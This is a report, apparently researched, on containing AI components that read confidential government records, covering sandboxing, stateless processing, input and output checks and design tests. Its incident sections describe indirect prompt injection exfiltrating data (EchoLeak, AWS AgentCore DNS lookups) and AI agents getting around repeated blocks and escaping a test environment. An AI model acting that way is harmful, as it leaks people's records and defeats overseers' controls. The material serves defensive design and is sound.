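# Containing AI systems that read confidential government records: sandboxing, stateless processing, input and output checks, and the risks that remain

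## What these systems do and why the records they read put them at risk

Government departments hold large numbers of records that they may not freely disclose, such as benefit claims, tax files, medical reports, asylum interviews and officials' correspondence. Reading them is slow, and departments in Britain and the United States now give part of the work to AI systems. Most of these systems use a large language model ("model" for short), a program that predicts what comes next in a sequence of text. The model is normally the AI component of a larger records system, the part that reads a record and returns a result such as a summary, a category or a list of passages to black out.

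Such a component has to read confidential material to be useful, and much of that material comes from people outside the department, some of whom have a stake in the outcome. Containment means limiting what the component can access, keep and send out, whatever the model does. The argument for placing those limits outside the model is based on how models read text.

### What departments use them for

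The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a model to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that pilot staff with summaries got through a transcript 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, based on times the staff logged themselves. Technical specialists checked every summary before releasing it and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. The next day, the minister Alex Norris gave a written answer to a parliamentary question about how the department would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers (Home Office, *Asylum*, 2026). He stressed that decision-makers must still read all the evidence, and pointed to quality checks on interviews and decisions and to feedback arrangements still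 in preparation. He did not mention any check of each summary like the one in the pilots.

Sorting letters is a simpler task, done on a much larger scale. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which administers most British benefits, scans about 25,000 letters a day with a system described in its November 2025 transparency record, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. One part looks for signs that the writer may be in trouble, under themes such as suicide or domestic abuse. The other sorts the remaining letters by subject, such as a change of address. Staff receive document numbers and themes, then open the original letters and decide what to do. Both parts use the same model, which is small and old by current standards and estimates how well each predefined label fits a text. A related tool, described in DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, flags online messages from claimants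 that may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer those first.

Other systems help officials decide what they can release. FCDO Services, which works for the British foreign ministry, has a system that marks possibly sensitive passages in documents bound for permanent preservation and notes which Freedom of Information Act exemption may apply. The UK government describes it in a November 2025 guide to old digital files, part of its *AI Insights* series. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) is comparing two products that find and redact personal data in digitised records. It is also piloting a search engine that matches meaning as well as keywords in presidential email archives.

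Sensitive records such as email are difficult to use even in experiments. According to the Government Digital Service's *How we used AI to help government manage its email backlog* (2026), a team there wanted to group old emails by content so that records specialists would not have to open them one at a time. Real mailboxes held too much personal and legally protected material for development work, so the team had a model write realistic false emails and built its prototype on those. This avoided the risk of using real emails but did not show how the prototype would perform on them.

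### What makes a record confidential

A government-held document is a confidential record if a law, a classification or a duty of confidence restricts its disclosure. All three can apply to one document. A doctor's report in a benefit file, for example, is subject to the statute that governs benefit information, the department's security marking and the doctor's duty of confidence to the patient.

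Under *Guidance 1.1*, the part of the British government's classification policy that covers everyday work, all official information is OFFICIAL unless its creator puts it in a higher tier. The creator adds the marking -SENSITIVE where disclosure could cause moderate, short-term damage to the government, or moderate harm or distress to individuals. Personal data does not receive the marking automatically, but departments have to give particular thought to health data, criminal records, children's data and large collections. Staff should keep copies of a marked document to a minimum, save it only where everyone with access needs to know its contents, and send it outside the organisation only on a strict need-to-know basis. An AI component affects each of these duties because it makes at least a temporary copy of the document and may send it to a supplier's computers.

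Disclosing confidential records can also be a crime. Section 123 of Britain's Social Security Administration Act 1992 makes it an offence for current or former benefits staff to disclose, without lawful authority, information about a particular person that they acquired through their work.

Section 6103 of the US Internal Revenue Code, *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information*, similarly makes returns and return information confidential unless the code itself authorises disclosure. According to a US House committee report on a later bill, federal employees break the law even by inspecting tax records without authorisation, so a record can reach the wrong reader without leaving the agency. Under the report's description, "return information" also includes documents the tax authority creates to determine what someone owes. On that reading, a summary that a model writes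 for the same purpose would probably need the same protection as the file it summarises.

### A benefits department's tool

A hypothetical benefits department receives 50,000 case files a year. Its AI component reads one file per model call, writes a one-page summary and assigns one of four urgency labels. The caseworker handling the claim sees the summary. The label also goes to the team that allocates work and to the case-management software, which uses it to order the queue.

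Several people write the records the model reads. The claimant fills in the form and adds letters, bank statements and perhaps a long account of what has gone wrong. A doctor supplies a medical report. Landlords, employers, relatives and former partners send letters, sometimes hostile ones. Only the caseworker's notes are written inside the department, and they often quote the other documents. A doctor's name on a medical report doesn't guarantee its contents, because the report may reach the department through the claimant.

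Most of these people want nothing improper, but a claimant may want the file at the top of the queue, and a former partner may want the claimant's new address. The department cannot tell from the type of document whether its writer wants something improper, and the component has to read every page.

### How a model reads a file

The UK government's December 2025 guide to generative AI, also in the *AI Insights* series, describes how these systems generate text. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers that captures some of its meaning, and adds information about its position. The model passes these numbers through many layers of calculation, in which the tokens influence one another, and predicts the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

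A model's prompt is everything it receives for one answer. In the benefits tool, the prompt begins with the department's standing instructions, called the system prompt, which tell the model to summarise the file on one page and then choose a label. The text of the case file follows. Many systems also include a user prompt, which is a question typed by a member of staff, and some fetch and add further documents. A developer can put markers between the parts, but the markers are themselves tokens in the same sequence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, trace the weakness to this arrangement. Ordinary programs receive different kinds of input through separate channels, whereas a model processes trusted and untrusted text as one sequence, and untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

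Prompt injection is text that exploits this to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The injection is direct when the attacker types into the system, and indirect when the text arrives inside a document that the model has been asked to read. Outsiders can't type into the benefits tool, so the risk is almost entirely from indirect injection, such as a sentence in a letter that is meant for the model and that the caseworker may never notice. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 27 focused on hiding the planted text from detection.

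### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have seen a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. In the early years of the web, many sites inserted whatever a visitor typed, such as a surname, directly into a query. A visitor who typed SQL instead of a surname could make the database execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the database a fixed query and the surname separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value to look up.

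*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that it is dangerous to expect a similar remedy for prompt injection, as many engineers do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the piece in December 2025, and its author, David C, is the centre's technical director for platforms research. The parameterised query works because a database carries out instructions but only stores or compares data, so an engineer can enforce the difference. A model processes both in the same way, by predicting the next token from all the tokens so far, so an engineer cannot confine the contents of a letter to an operation that treats them only as data.

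Developers can make a successful attack less likely, but not impossible, by training a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, marking which part of the prompt is data, or running a detector over incoming text. In David C's account, all of these defences add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not have one built in. David C also warns against detecting attacks with lists of forbidden phrases, which an attacker can always reword.

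David C proposes a different comparison, with what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. The benefits tool fits this description because it is allowed to open the whole case file and the former partner is not, so a line in the former partner's letter might trick the tool into using that access for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose authority it acts. David C calls a model "inherently confusable" because nothing in how it works reliably separates the department's requests from those in the letter. Designers should therefore try to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and if a department cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be wrong for a model.

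This argument concerns current models, so David C says only that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated. A future design might keep instructions and data apart from the start. How often attacks succeed varies with the model and the defence, so it has to be measured rather than inferred from the lack of a boundary. A department deciding today needs only the weaker conclusion that no supplier can promise a model immune to attacks in the documents it reads. The evidence so far supports that conclusion. When Wang and colleagues tested eight defences for models that operate other software, none provided trustworthy protection while keeping the model useful and fast.

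### Three harms, with and without an attacker

For the benefits department the damage can take three forms.

Data leakage means that confidential content reaches a person or system not entitled to it. The summary is the output most likely to leak such content because it is free text and can include an address or a diagnosis, whereas a single label from a list of four can contain almost no information.

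The system can give a false result. The label matters more for this harm, because one wrong word can leave a desperate claimant at the bottom of the queue. David C gives the example of a recruitment system in which a candidate hides text in a CV instructing the model to approve it. Researchers have given this family of attacks the most attention. Wang and colleagues class 30 of their 37 papers as covering attacks on the integrity of a system's behaviour or results, and four as covering attacks on confidentiality. Six of the 37 are specifically about tampering with the score that an automated reviewer or evaluator gives. These are counts of papers, so they are weak evidence of how often each attack occurs in practice.

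The system can also take an action that nobody in the department wants, such as sending a message or changing a record. The danger grows as the component is given more tools to operate. The benefits tool cannot operate any, but the case-management software moves files according to the label, so a falsified label still causes a small action without any person intervening.

None of these harms requires an attacker. The 9% of asylum summaries that the Home Office withdrew were wrong although nobody had tampered with them. Records can also leak through faults or careless use. An official may paste a case file into a free public chatbot, and the *AI Insights* guide to generative AI warns that the provider may use whatever it receives. A supplier under contract may still retain text to monitor for abuse. An assistant built into office software may be able to reach everything its user can, including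 forgotten folders that the user should never have had access to.

A department needs different controls for accidents and attacks. A detector for planted instructions does not keep confidential text out of a supplier's log files, and a strict deletion rule does not stop instructions hidden in a letter from changing the label the system assigns. Engineers can also look for accidents in advance, because these tend to follow the system's normal routes, while an attacker searches for a route the engineers overlooked.

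There are three main kinds of control. Isolation limits the files, networks and tools that the component can reach, which also limits the ways content can leave. Stateless processing keeps neither a file's content nor anything derived from it after the component has returned its answer. Input checks examine or alter a document before the model reads it, and output checks examine the answer before a person or another system receives it.

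DWP's letter scanner uses a safeguard from each family. It has no connection to or from the internet, and it deletes the data it used to classify a letter. It also redacts personal details before the model reads the text, and it returns only themes and document numbers. DWP reports that its security reviewers found no vulnerabilities. Even after redaction, an account of domestic violence is still sensitive, and staff can use the document number to trace the writer, which they need to do to offer help. The published record describes accuracy tests on synthetic letters, public examples and two redacted real letters, but it mentions no test with a letter written to mislead the model.

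## Deciding whether an AI system may read the records

A department can settle much of this question before it chooses a model or a supplier. The NCSC takes this approach in its interim advice of 20 August 2026. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the centre wants organisations to decide first how much autonomy a system needs, then check its prompts, tools, networks and connected services for what could go wrong. The advice concerns AI agents, which choose and carry out their own steps, but the exercise works equally well for a program that only writes summaries.

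### Listing the ways in and out

The department first lists every source of text the model will read, including the system prompt and anything the software fetches while running. It then records who can add to or change each source, directly or indirectly.

The next entry, the records the component can see, should list everything its user account could open, which is often more than the designers intended. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies in May 2026, gives the example of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

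The department then lists every tool the model can call, meaning any function in other software that it can trigger, such as a database search or an email sender. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection may be able to do whatever a person with direct access to those tools could do. The department also lists credentials. According to Mascellino, the NCSC counts keys, access grants and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", the damage it could do if it went wrong. Finally, the department lists the outbound channels, the routes by which information can leave, which always include the model's own answer.

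For the benefits tool the inventory is short.

| | The benefits tool | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | System prompt, claim form, claimant's letters and bank statements, medical report, other people's letters, caseworker's notes | Notes that quote the other documents |
| Who can write it | Department staff, the claimant, doctors, landlords, employers, relatives, former partners | A claimant who passes on the doctor's report and could alter it |
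| Records it can see | One case file per call | Every other file, if the component's account can open them |
| Tools it can call | None | Case-management software that acts on the label |
| Outbound channels | Summary to the caseworker; label to the allocation team and the queue | A supplier that runs the model and receives the whole file; error logs; links and images in the summary |

If the caseworker's screen loads an image from a web address in the summary, or the caseworker clicks a link there, the request can carry words from the file to whoever controls that address. Showing the summary as plain text, with no clickable links or loaded images, prevents this.

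Someone has to redo the inventory whenever the system changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent whose owners checked its permissions only at launch. An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and can then alter contracts and approve payments. A benefits department could create the same risk by adding an address lookup one year and automatic letters the next without redoing the inventory.

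### Tests for a dangerous combination

The risk comes from combinations of the properties in the table. No single one is reason to reject the tool, since plenty of harmless software reads confidential files or accepts letters from strangers.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against any system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. With all three, an attacker can plant text that makes the model look up private information and pass it on. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) describes a real example from 2025, called EchoLeak, in its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026). An attacker's email sat in a user's mailbox until Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, retrieved it to answer a question. The planted text made Copilot gather private information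 from earlier chats and send it to the attacker's servers, without the user clicking on anything.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had reported such attacks. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This is decent evidence for the test, although it covers only cases that researchers found and published.

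The benefits tool must handle both private data and untrusted content to do its job, so whether it passes depends on whether an attacker could use it to send data out. It passes if the component has no network access that an attacker could use and the summary appears as plain text, but fails if the screen displays live links.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a broader test, and the benefits tool does worse on it. Meta's developers allow an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

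- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a database entry. A new session begins when the model restarts with a fresh prompt. An agent that needs all three properties in one session must not run on its own. A person must approve its actions, or the developers must find another reliable way to validate them.

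Because the benefits tool handles each file in a separate session, a letter in one file cannot reach the model while it reads another. Within a session, however, the tool has all three properties if the label counts as a change of state. It seems right to count it, because the claimant waits just as long whether the model reorders the queue itself or only produces a word that ordinary software uses to reorder it.

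One remedy is for an official to confirm each label before the queue moves. With 50,000 files a year, that means checking about 200 labels every working day, which would take more than three hours at a minute each. Meta also warns that people may confirm such requests blindly, in which case the department would spend staff time on the check and get little benefit.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because his own test covers only data theft, but he objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the property about sensitive systems was meant to include any system that matters, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the benefits queue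 is itself a sensitive system, so removing names from the files would not make it safe to automate.

David C reports a third test from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. David C concludes that a model that reads emails from strangers should have only tools that one would give a stranger. The model in the benefits tool has no tools to remove, but the label is again a problem, because claimants have no right to set their own place in the queue.

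The result is much more restrictive if "privileges" includes access to data. A former partner is not entitled to the claimant's address or diagnosis, so once the model has read the former partner's letter, it should lose access to both and can no longer summarise the file. The department could have the model read each letter separately and combine the results afterwards, which is a simple form of the split designs described later.

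So a version of the tool with a plain-text summary passes Willison's test, but under Meta's a person must confirm the label. A strict reading of the privilege rule would bar the tool from reading a mixed file at all, and would exclude nearly every useful summariser of case files. The rule is still useful for spotting documents that should not go in the same prompt, such as a hostile letter and a page with a secret address.

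All three are rules for designers, and their proponents give no figures for how much risk they remove. They also leave a gap that matters a great deal to a benefits department. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's answer as a "lower consequence" result of prompt injection, which its rule does not cover. Yet a landlord's letter might lead the model to omit an eviction date from its summary, and the claimant could lose their home because the caseworker trusted it.

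### What six cyber agencies advised in May 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026, advises organisations never to give agentic AI broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote the paper with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency.

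The agencies' advice covers agentic AI, which they distinguish from generative AI, so it doesn't exclude all AI from confidential records. Generative AI produces text or images for people to use or act on. An agentic system also has tools, outside data sources and often a memory, and it can plan and act without a person stepping in.

The Home Office's asylum summariser is a generative tool rather than an agent, since officials read its output and take the decisions. DWP's letter scanner, which only attaches predefined themes to letters, isn't an agent either. An assistant would be an agent if an official could ask it why a claim was late and leave it to search the case system, choose which files to open and write to the claimant's doctor. The benefits tool is a borderline case. It probably isn't an agent, because it makes no plans and chooses no actions, but its label takes effect before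 anyone looks at it.

A system that falls outside the guidance can still be unsafe. The agencies note that agents are susceptible to prompt injection because of the language models inside them, and a summariser contains the same kind of model.

The agencies also do not define a "non-sensitive" task. Even rescheduling medical appointments requires an agent to read medical notes, so a cautious department would treat that task as sensitive. Elsewhere in the guidance, though, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that agentic systems often hold much sensitive information. They recommend controls against data loss, and human approval before an agent sends data over a network or deletes critical records. Those measures would have little purpose if the agencies meant to forbid every agent from handling sensitive data. The sentence about low-risk tasks is best read as strong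 advice for the present, while standards and evaluation methods are immature.

Two of the agencies later gave somewhat less restrictive advice. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems. It still advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses, but described how they could then give an agent more autonomy and privileges as their confidence grew, with human approval for sensitive actions. Mascellino reports that the NCSC's August advice includes measures for higher-risk deployments, such as running the agent in a sandbox. Formal guidance will eventually replace that advice.

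David C's caution about intolerable remaining risk covers both kinds of system, and a department can apply it to particular files instead of the whole caseload. If a claimant is hiding from a violent former partner, a leaked address could put the claimant in physical danger, so staff might summarise such files by hand. They would need a way to identify these files before the model reads anything.

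### The case for using AI on sensitive records

Other officials put more weight on the risks of restricting AI use. NCSC-IE calls itself "fully supportive" of AI adoption across the Irish public sector, but asks each body to carry out a risk assessment first. Restricted access concerns it partly because of "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that an organisation has not approved. In half of the organisations that answered its survey, only some staff could use cloud-based language models. NCSC-IE considers this proportionate caution in some cases, but in others a gap that exposes the organisation to more unapproved use.

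Surveys suggest that unsanctioned use of AI tools at work is common. In a 2026 Thomson Reuters survey, 34% of professionals across industries admitted using tools their organisation had not sanctioned. In a survey by the security company BlackFog, cited by ITPro, the figure was 49%. Both surveys rely on self-reporting, and neither measures how often officials paste confidential records into a chatbot.

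Approval does not remove the danger either. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026) concerns Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, who used ChatGPT for work in 2025 under a temporary exception to the agency's block. ITPro reported that sensitive documents went into the public version. The episode suggests that a department needs to offer something better than an exemption to use a public chatbot. It is poor evidence that bans drive people to unapproved tools, because Gottumukkala had permission.

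Supporters also point to delay and human error. Some people who write to DWP are in danger, and protecting their letters does not help them if nobody has opened the letters. People also misread files, particularly long ones read in a hurry. To judge the asylum summaries that Home Office specialists withdrew, one would want to know how often officials make comparable mistakes when working from the full transcript under normal time pressure.

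These are good arguments for an approved tool that does a defined job, but much weaker ones for an agent with wide powers. NCSC-IE, though enthusiastic, includes an imagined case in which a criminal takes over a tax authority's agents. The agents pay out fraudulent refunds, switch off fraud warnings and hand over taxpayers' data, all faster than any single corrupt official could. Scale is a risk with simpler systems too, because a flaw in one model can recur in thousands of files, whereas different caseworkers tend to make different mistakes.

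Australia has tried to base the decision on the type of data. Its Digital Transformation Agency (2025) issued guidance on public AI tools in October 2025, when it saw a risk that staff would use them unknowingly or improperly. *Not sensitive?*, a note by the law firm Mallesons, describes the change as a move from caution to controlled access, in which staff may put OFFICIAL information into public tools but nothing marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that at the Department of Finance, the classification of the data determines which tool an employee may use, whatever the task.

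The six agencies base their advice on tasks instead. A rule based on data is easier for staff to follow because a record may already carry a marking. But it does not cover what the tool may do with the record, so a department needs to decide both which records the tool may read and how it may use them.

### No AI, a model without tools, or an agent

The business case should seriously consider using no AI. In a summary of the joint guidance that New Business reprinted, the NCSC suggests asking whether an organisation could simplify a process, remove it or automate it in a less risky way. The benefits department could add a question about eviction dates to its claim form and let an ordinary program sort claims by the answer. Claimants could still lie, but staff would know which answer to check, and nothing written in a letter could change the order of the queue.

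A model without tools suits work that depends on reading long, untidy text, such as writing the one-page summary. The model receives one file and returns text, and a person decides what to do. For the benefits tool, the tests above also require that the summary appear as plain text and that the label not move a case until someone has confirmed it. Caseworkers also need time to open the original file, or they will in effect decide from the summary instead.

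An agent with tools could search across files, request missing documents and write to claimants. It would then meet all of Willison's conditions and have all of Meta's properties, and the May guidance weighs heavily against using it on confidential records. A department that went ahead would have to narrow the agent's access and have a person approve every consequential action. Meta describes a partial alternative in which the agent first does its research on the open web, then permanently loses its outside connection before it can see anything private. That might help an official who needs to compare a file with public information. The benefits tool doesn't need this, because the case file already contains everything the model has to read.

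## Sandboxing: limiting what the system can reach

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks, credentials and tools a program can use. The operating system and the network enforce these limits, so they still apply when a letter has misled the model. For the benefits tool, the department can use the inventory of routes in and out to identify what the sandbox has to allow, and the sandbox should block everything else.

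### Three programs that need different sandboxes

A model only produces text. The software around it opens files and network connections, so the sandbox has to enclose that software. A records system can include three quite different programs that need a sandbox.

The document parser turns PDFs, Word files and scans into plain text before the model reads anything. Parsers are complicated, and this one has to open files made by strangers. A hostile file can exploit a bug in the parser and run an attacker's code without any prompt injection. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of an open-source agent, warns that weaknesses in how the agent reads media files and unpacks archives can let an attacker reach sensitive files or escape the sandbox. The parser needs the tightest sandbox of the three, which is easy to arrange because the parser needs access to only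 one file and no network.

The model server holds the model and computes the answers. It usually needs graphics processors and takes a long time to load, so starting a new one for each case file is impractical, and one server handles many files in turn. It should accept requests only from the department's own software and make no outbound connections. Stateless processing addresses whether the server keeps anything between files.

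Some products also let the model write and run a program, for example to add up the figures in a spreadsheet. A stranger's document can influence what that program does, so the department must treat the program as if an attacker had written it. The benefits tool doesn't need this feature, and leaving it out is cheaper and safer than containing it.

### Isolating the program

Process isolation is the lightest layer. The operating system gives each running program its own memory. An administrator can also give the program its own user account and block the system calls it doesn't need. Programs use system calls to open files, start other programs or reach the network. With these limits in place, a parser under attacker control cannot read other programs' memory or open files that its account has no right to. This takes almost no computing power, although someone has to work out which calls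 the program needs. An assessor can test the file restrictions by logging in under the program's account and trying to open a forbidden file.

A container adds a private view of the machine, in which the program sees only its own files, processes and network connections. Containers start quickly and use little extra memory. However, all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let an attacker in one container reach the others. Deng and colleagues write that misconfigured sandbox policies also frequently let restricted sessions reach sensitive tools on the host machine. An assessor should therefore inspect the running container, because the design document may describe something stricter, and confirm that the container has no administrator rights and no access to the host's folders.

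A lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, gives each program its own kernel on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that simulates the hardware, which is small and offers few openings. MicroVMs need more memory than containers, start a little more slowly and take more engineering. Even if a microVM took a second to start, starting a new one for each of the benefits tool's 200 files a day would add less than four minutes of computing time. An assessor can check that each file gets a new machine by leaving a harmless marker file in one run and looking for it in the next.

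Limits on time, memory and the number of calls do more to keep the service running than to keep the records confidential. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe "sponge" attacks, which exhaust a system's computing power or memory, and recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks. In one of Deng and colleagues' case studies, a series of individually harmless steps produced a script that used up all of a machine's resources. Limits would also block some legitimate files, because a claimant with a long illness may send hundreds of pages. An assessor should submit an oversized but harmless file and confirm that the system sends it to a caseworker instead of dropping it.

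### Limiting the records and credentials

Even the strongest isolation is of little use if the program inside the sandbox can open every case file. The department can avoid this with a dispatcher, an ordinary program with no model in it, which copies one case file into the sandbox and collects the result. The component reads the copy and has no account on the case system. An attacker who controls the component can then see one claimant's file, which is still serious, but cannot read the other 49,999 or alter the original. However, the component can't look up an earlier claim when that would help. The dispatcher also needs broad access, so its code should be short enough for a reviewer to read in full. An assessor can test this by trying, from inside the sandbox, to open the file with the next case number and to change the original file.

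Some designs can't copy the file in, so the component has to fetch it with a credential such as a digital key. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise replacing long-lived keys with ones that expire when the job is complete, and limiting access to the exact resources, operations and times the job needs. For the benefits tool, that means a key that can read one case file for a few minutes and is useless to anyone who steals it later. The department has to run a service that issues these keys, and if that service fails, all summarising stops. To check the limits on a key, an assessor can try to reuse one from a finished test, then try a fresh one on a different file.

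The record store also has to check the key on every request. In another of the agencies' examples, a customer support agent keeps relying on permissions granted at start-up after an attacker has taken over a connected tool. The owners have also failed to separate their agents properly, so the attacker can move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

The component's activity logs need similar protection. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, because otherwise an attacker could erase the evidence. The log should record which file the component opened and when, but not the file's text, which would make the log another store of confidential records.

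### Closing the network

The safest network rule blocks all outbound traffic by default. An administrator then adds any destination the component needs to an allow-list, a short list of permitted addresses. This stops a compromised parser from sending a case file to an attacker's website. It also blocks automatic updates, licence checks and error reports, so staff have to supply updates another way and review the list when the system changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that incomplete or outdated allow-lists can give agents more access than their owners intended.

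A permitted address can be unsafe if outsiders can use it too. Amazon's S3 storage service, for example, holds files for anyone who opens an account, so a department that allows connections to all of S3 may also allow connections to an attacker's storage there. The list of permitted addresses should name the department's own storage area rather than S3 as a whole, and the storage service should reject the component's credentials anywhere else.

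An assessor should test the network block from inside the sandbox with every kind of traffic the machine can produce, while a colleague watches the network from outside. A failed web request is weak evidence that the block works, because the attempt may already have carried data out.

### Choosing where to run it

The hosting decision determines who operates the machines and who could reach them.

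| Hosting | Threats it removes or reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud | Poor maintenance by a department without specialist staff | The supplier receives the file; wrong settings can expose it |
| Government-authorised cloud | Some weaknesses in the supplier's security, which an outside assessor has examined | The supplier still receives the file; the department can still choose unsafe settings |
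| Department's own servers | Access by an outside AI supplier | Late repairs, careless or dishonest staff, and any internet connection |
| Disconnected network | Theft over the internet and direct attack from it | Hostile documents, insiders, removable drives, and leaks through the answer |

A commercial cloud is usually the quickest to set up and offers the widest choice of models. Government authorisation, such as approval under the US programme FedRAMP, means assessors have checked a service against a common set of security requirements. Some authorised services also restrict where data goes and which staff can access it. Authorisation doesn't change how a model processes a letter or certify the settings a department chooses.

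A department that runs the AI on its own servers can keep case files away from the supplier entirely, but it has to buy the hardware, keep the software up to date and find people who can do both. It is also normally limited to models it can download. A disconnected network adds more work because staff must check every update and carry it in, which may delay urgent fixes.

DWP's letter scanner shows that a system can do useful work without an internet connection, at least with a small model that assigns themes. Disconnecting the benefits tool would stop planted text from making the parser or the caseworker's screen contact an outside server. It would not prevent a false summary, because the misleading letter arrives in the case file and the summary goes to the caseworker as usual.

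### The answer is a permitted route

A sandbox restricts the routes by which data can leave, but it has to let the model's answer out. If planted text makes the model copy a secret address into the summary, the sandbox will let the summary through. The caseworker may be entitled to see the address, but could then paste the summary into a letter to the former partner. A false summary is even harder for the sandbox to detect. The component has read the one file it was allowed to read and returned one page, so nothing in its network traffic or file access looks wrong.

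In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) divides an agent into seven layers and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Many attacks, however, cross layers. If misleading text causes the model to try to send a file over the network, a network block can stop the transfer even though it cannot recognise the text. The block cannot stop an attack that only causes the model to write a false sentence in its summary.

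Sandboxing is therefore most useful against theft through unauthorised routes and against hostile files that take over the parser. Protecting against false or indiscreet answers requires other controls, such as checking the output or separating the model that reads untrusted text from the parts of the application that take actions.

### Sandboxes that failed in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented case involves Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that runs code written by a model. Customers can choose how much network access the code gets, and AWS advertised the Sandbox setting as "complete isolation with no external access". According to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), the setting blocked ordinary connections but still allowed name lookups, which turn a web name into a numerical address. A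 lookup can end at a server run by whoever owns the name, so it can carry data out and the reply can carry instructions back.

BeyondTrust's researchers showed that text planted in a spreadsheet could lead a model to write code that opened this channel, and then read dummy customer records and access keys from the account's storage. The failures were in the network rule and the permissions, not in the microVM around the code, which BeyondTrust praises AWS for using. A default role in AWS's starter kit allowed the code to read all the account's S3 storage and all its stored secrets, so one malicious spreadsheet could have exposed far more than its own contents.

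BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 1 September 2025. AWS released a fix in November and withdrew it, then decided in December to change the product's description instead. Until the description changed, a department could have found the gap only by testing for it. While the channel remained open, AWS directed customers who needed complete isolation to another setting, which lets them control name lookups but takes more work to configure. AWS closed the channel in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings.

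Researchers also found a problem with credentials in the same product family. A cloud machine often gets its credentials from a small internal service. *Cracks in the Bedrock*, zabuqasem's summary of work by the research group Unit 42, reports that AgentCore's version of this service did not require a session token, so a common type of web flaw in an agent could have exposed the machine's credentials. This account is second-hand, but BeyondTrust notes that another company, Sonrai Security, had also extracted credentials through AgentCore's internal service. The usual fix is to require the token. Short-lived credentials with narrow permissions limit the damage if that fails.

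EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, sent stolen text out through a permitted destination. Copilot's page could load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other sites. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. The case gives departments writing an allow-list a reason to check whether each approved service can pass traffic on to other sites.

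Deng and colleagues found that OpenClaw lets users switch off its sandbox and its check on plugin signatures, which verifies where added software comes from. A department should allow only administrators to change such settings and configure the system so that it cannot start without its sandbox.

### What the Medicare incident shows about access to records

All these controls restrict the department's own AI component. An incident in Australia shows why the records also need their own access controls that apply to every program.

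According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) on 24 September, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June to a public website that reports Medicare statistics. OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. The agent got around repeated blocks, reached public and non-public files, and wrote files to the server. The agent was not a government tool, so the incident does not show how well departments contain their own AI systems.

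Judging by official statements, the "non-public files" were less sensitive than patients' records. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, although investigations were continuing. His deputy, Richard Marles, was firmer. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), he described the data as aggregated medical statistics and said, "No individual's medical data was accessed here."

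People disagreed at first about whether the agent broke through a control or found none. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived code from the website sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no login. On that evidence, the agent might just have followed the site's own directions, and the files it wrote might have been routine chart images.

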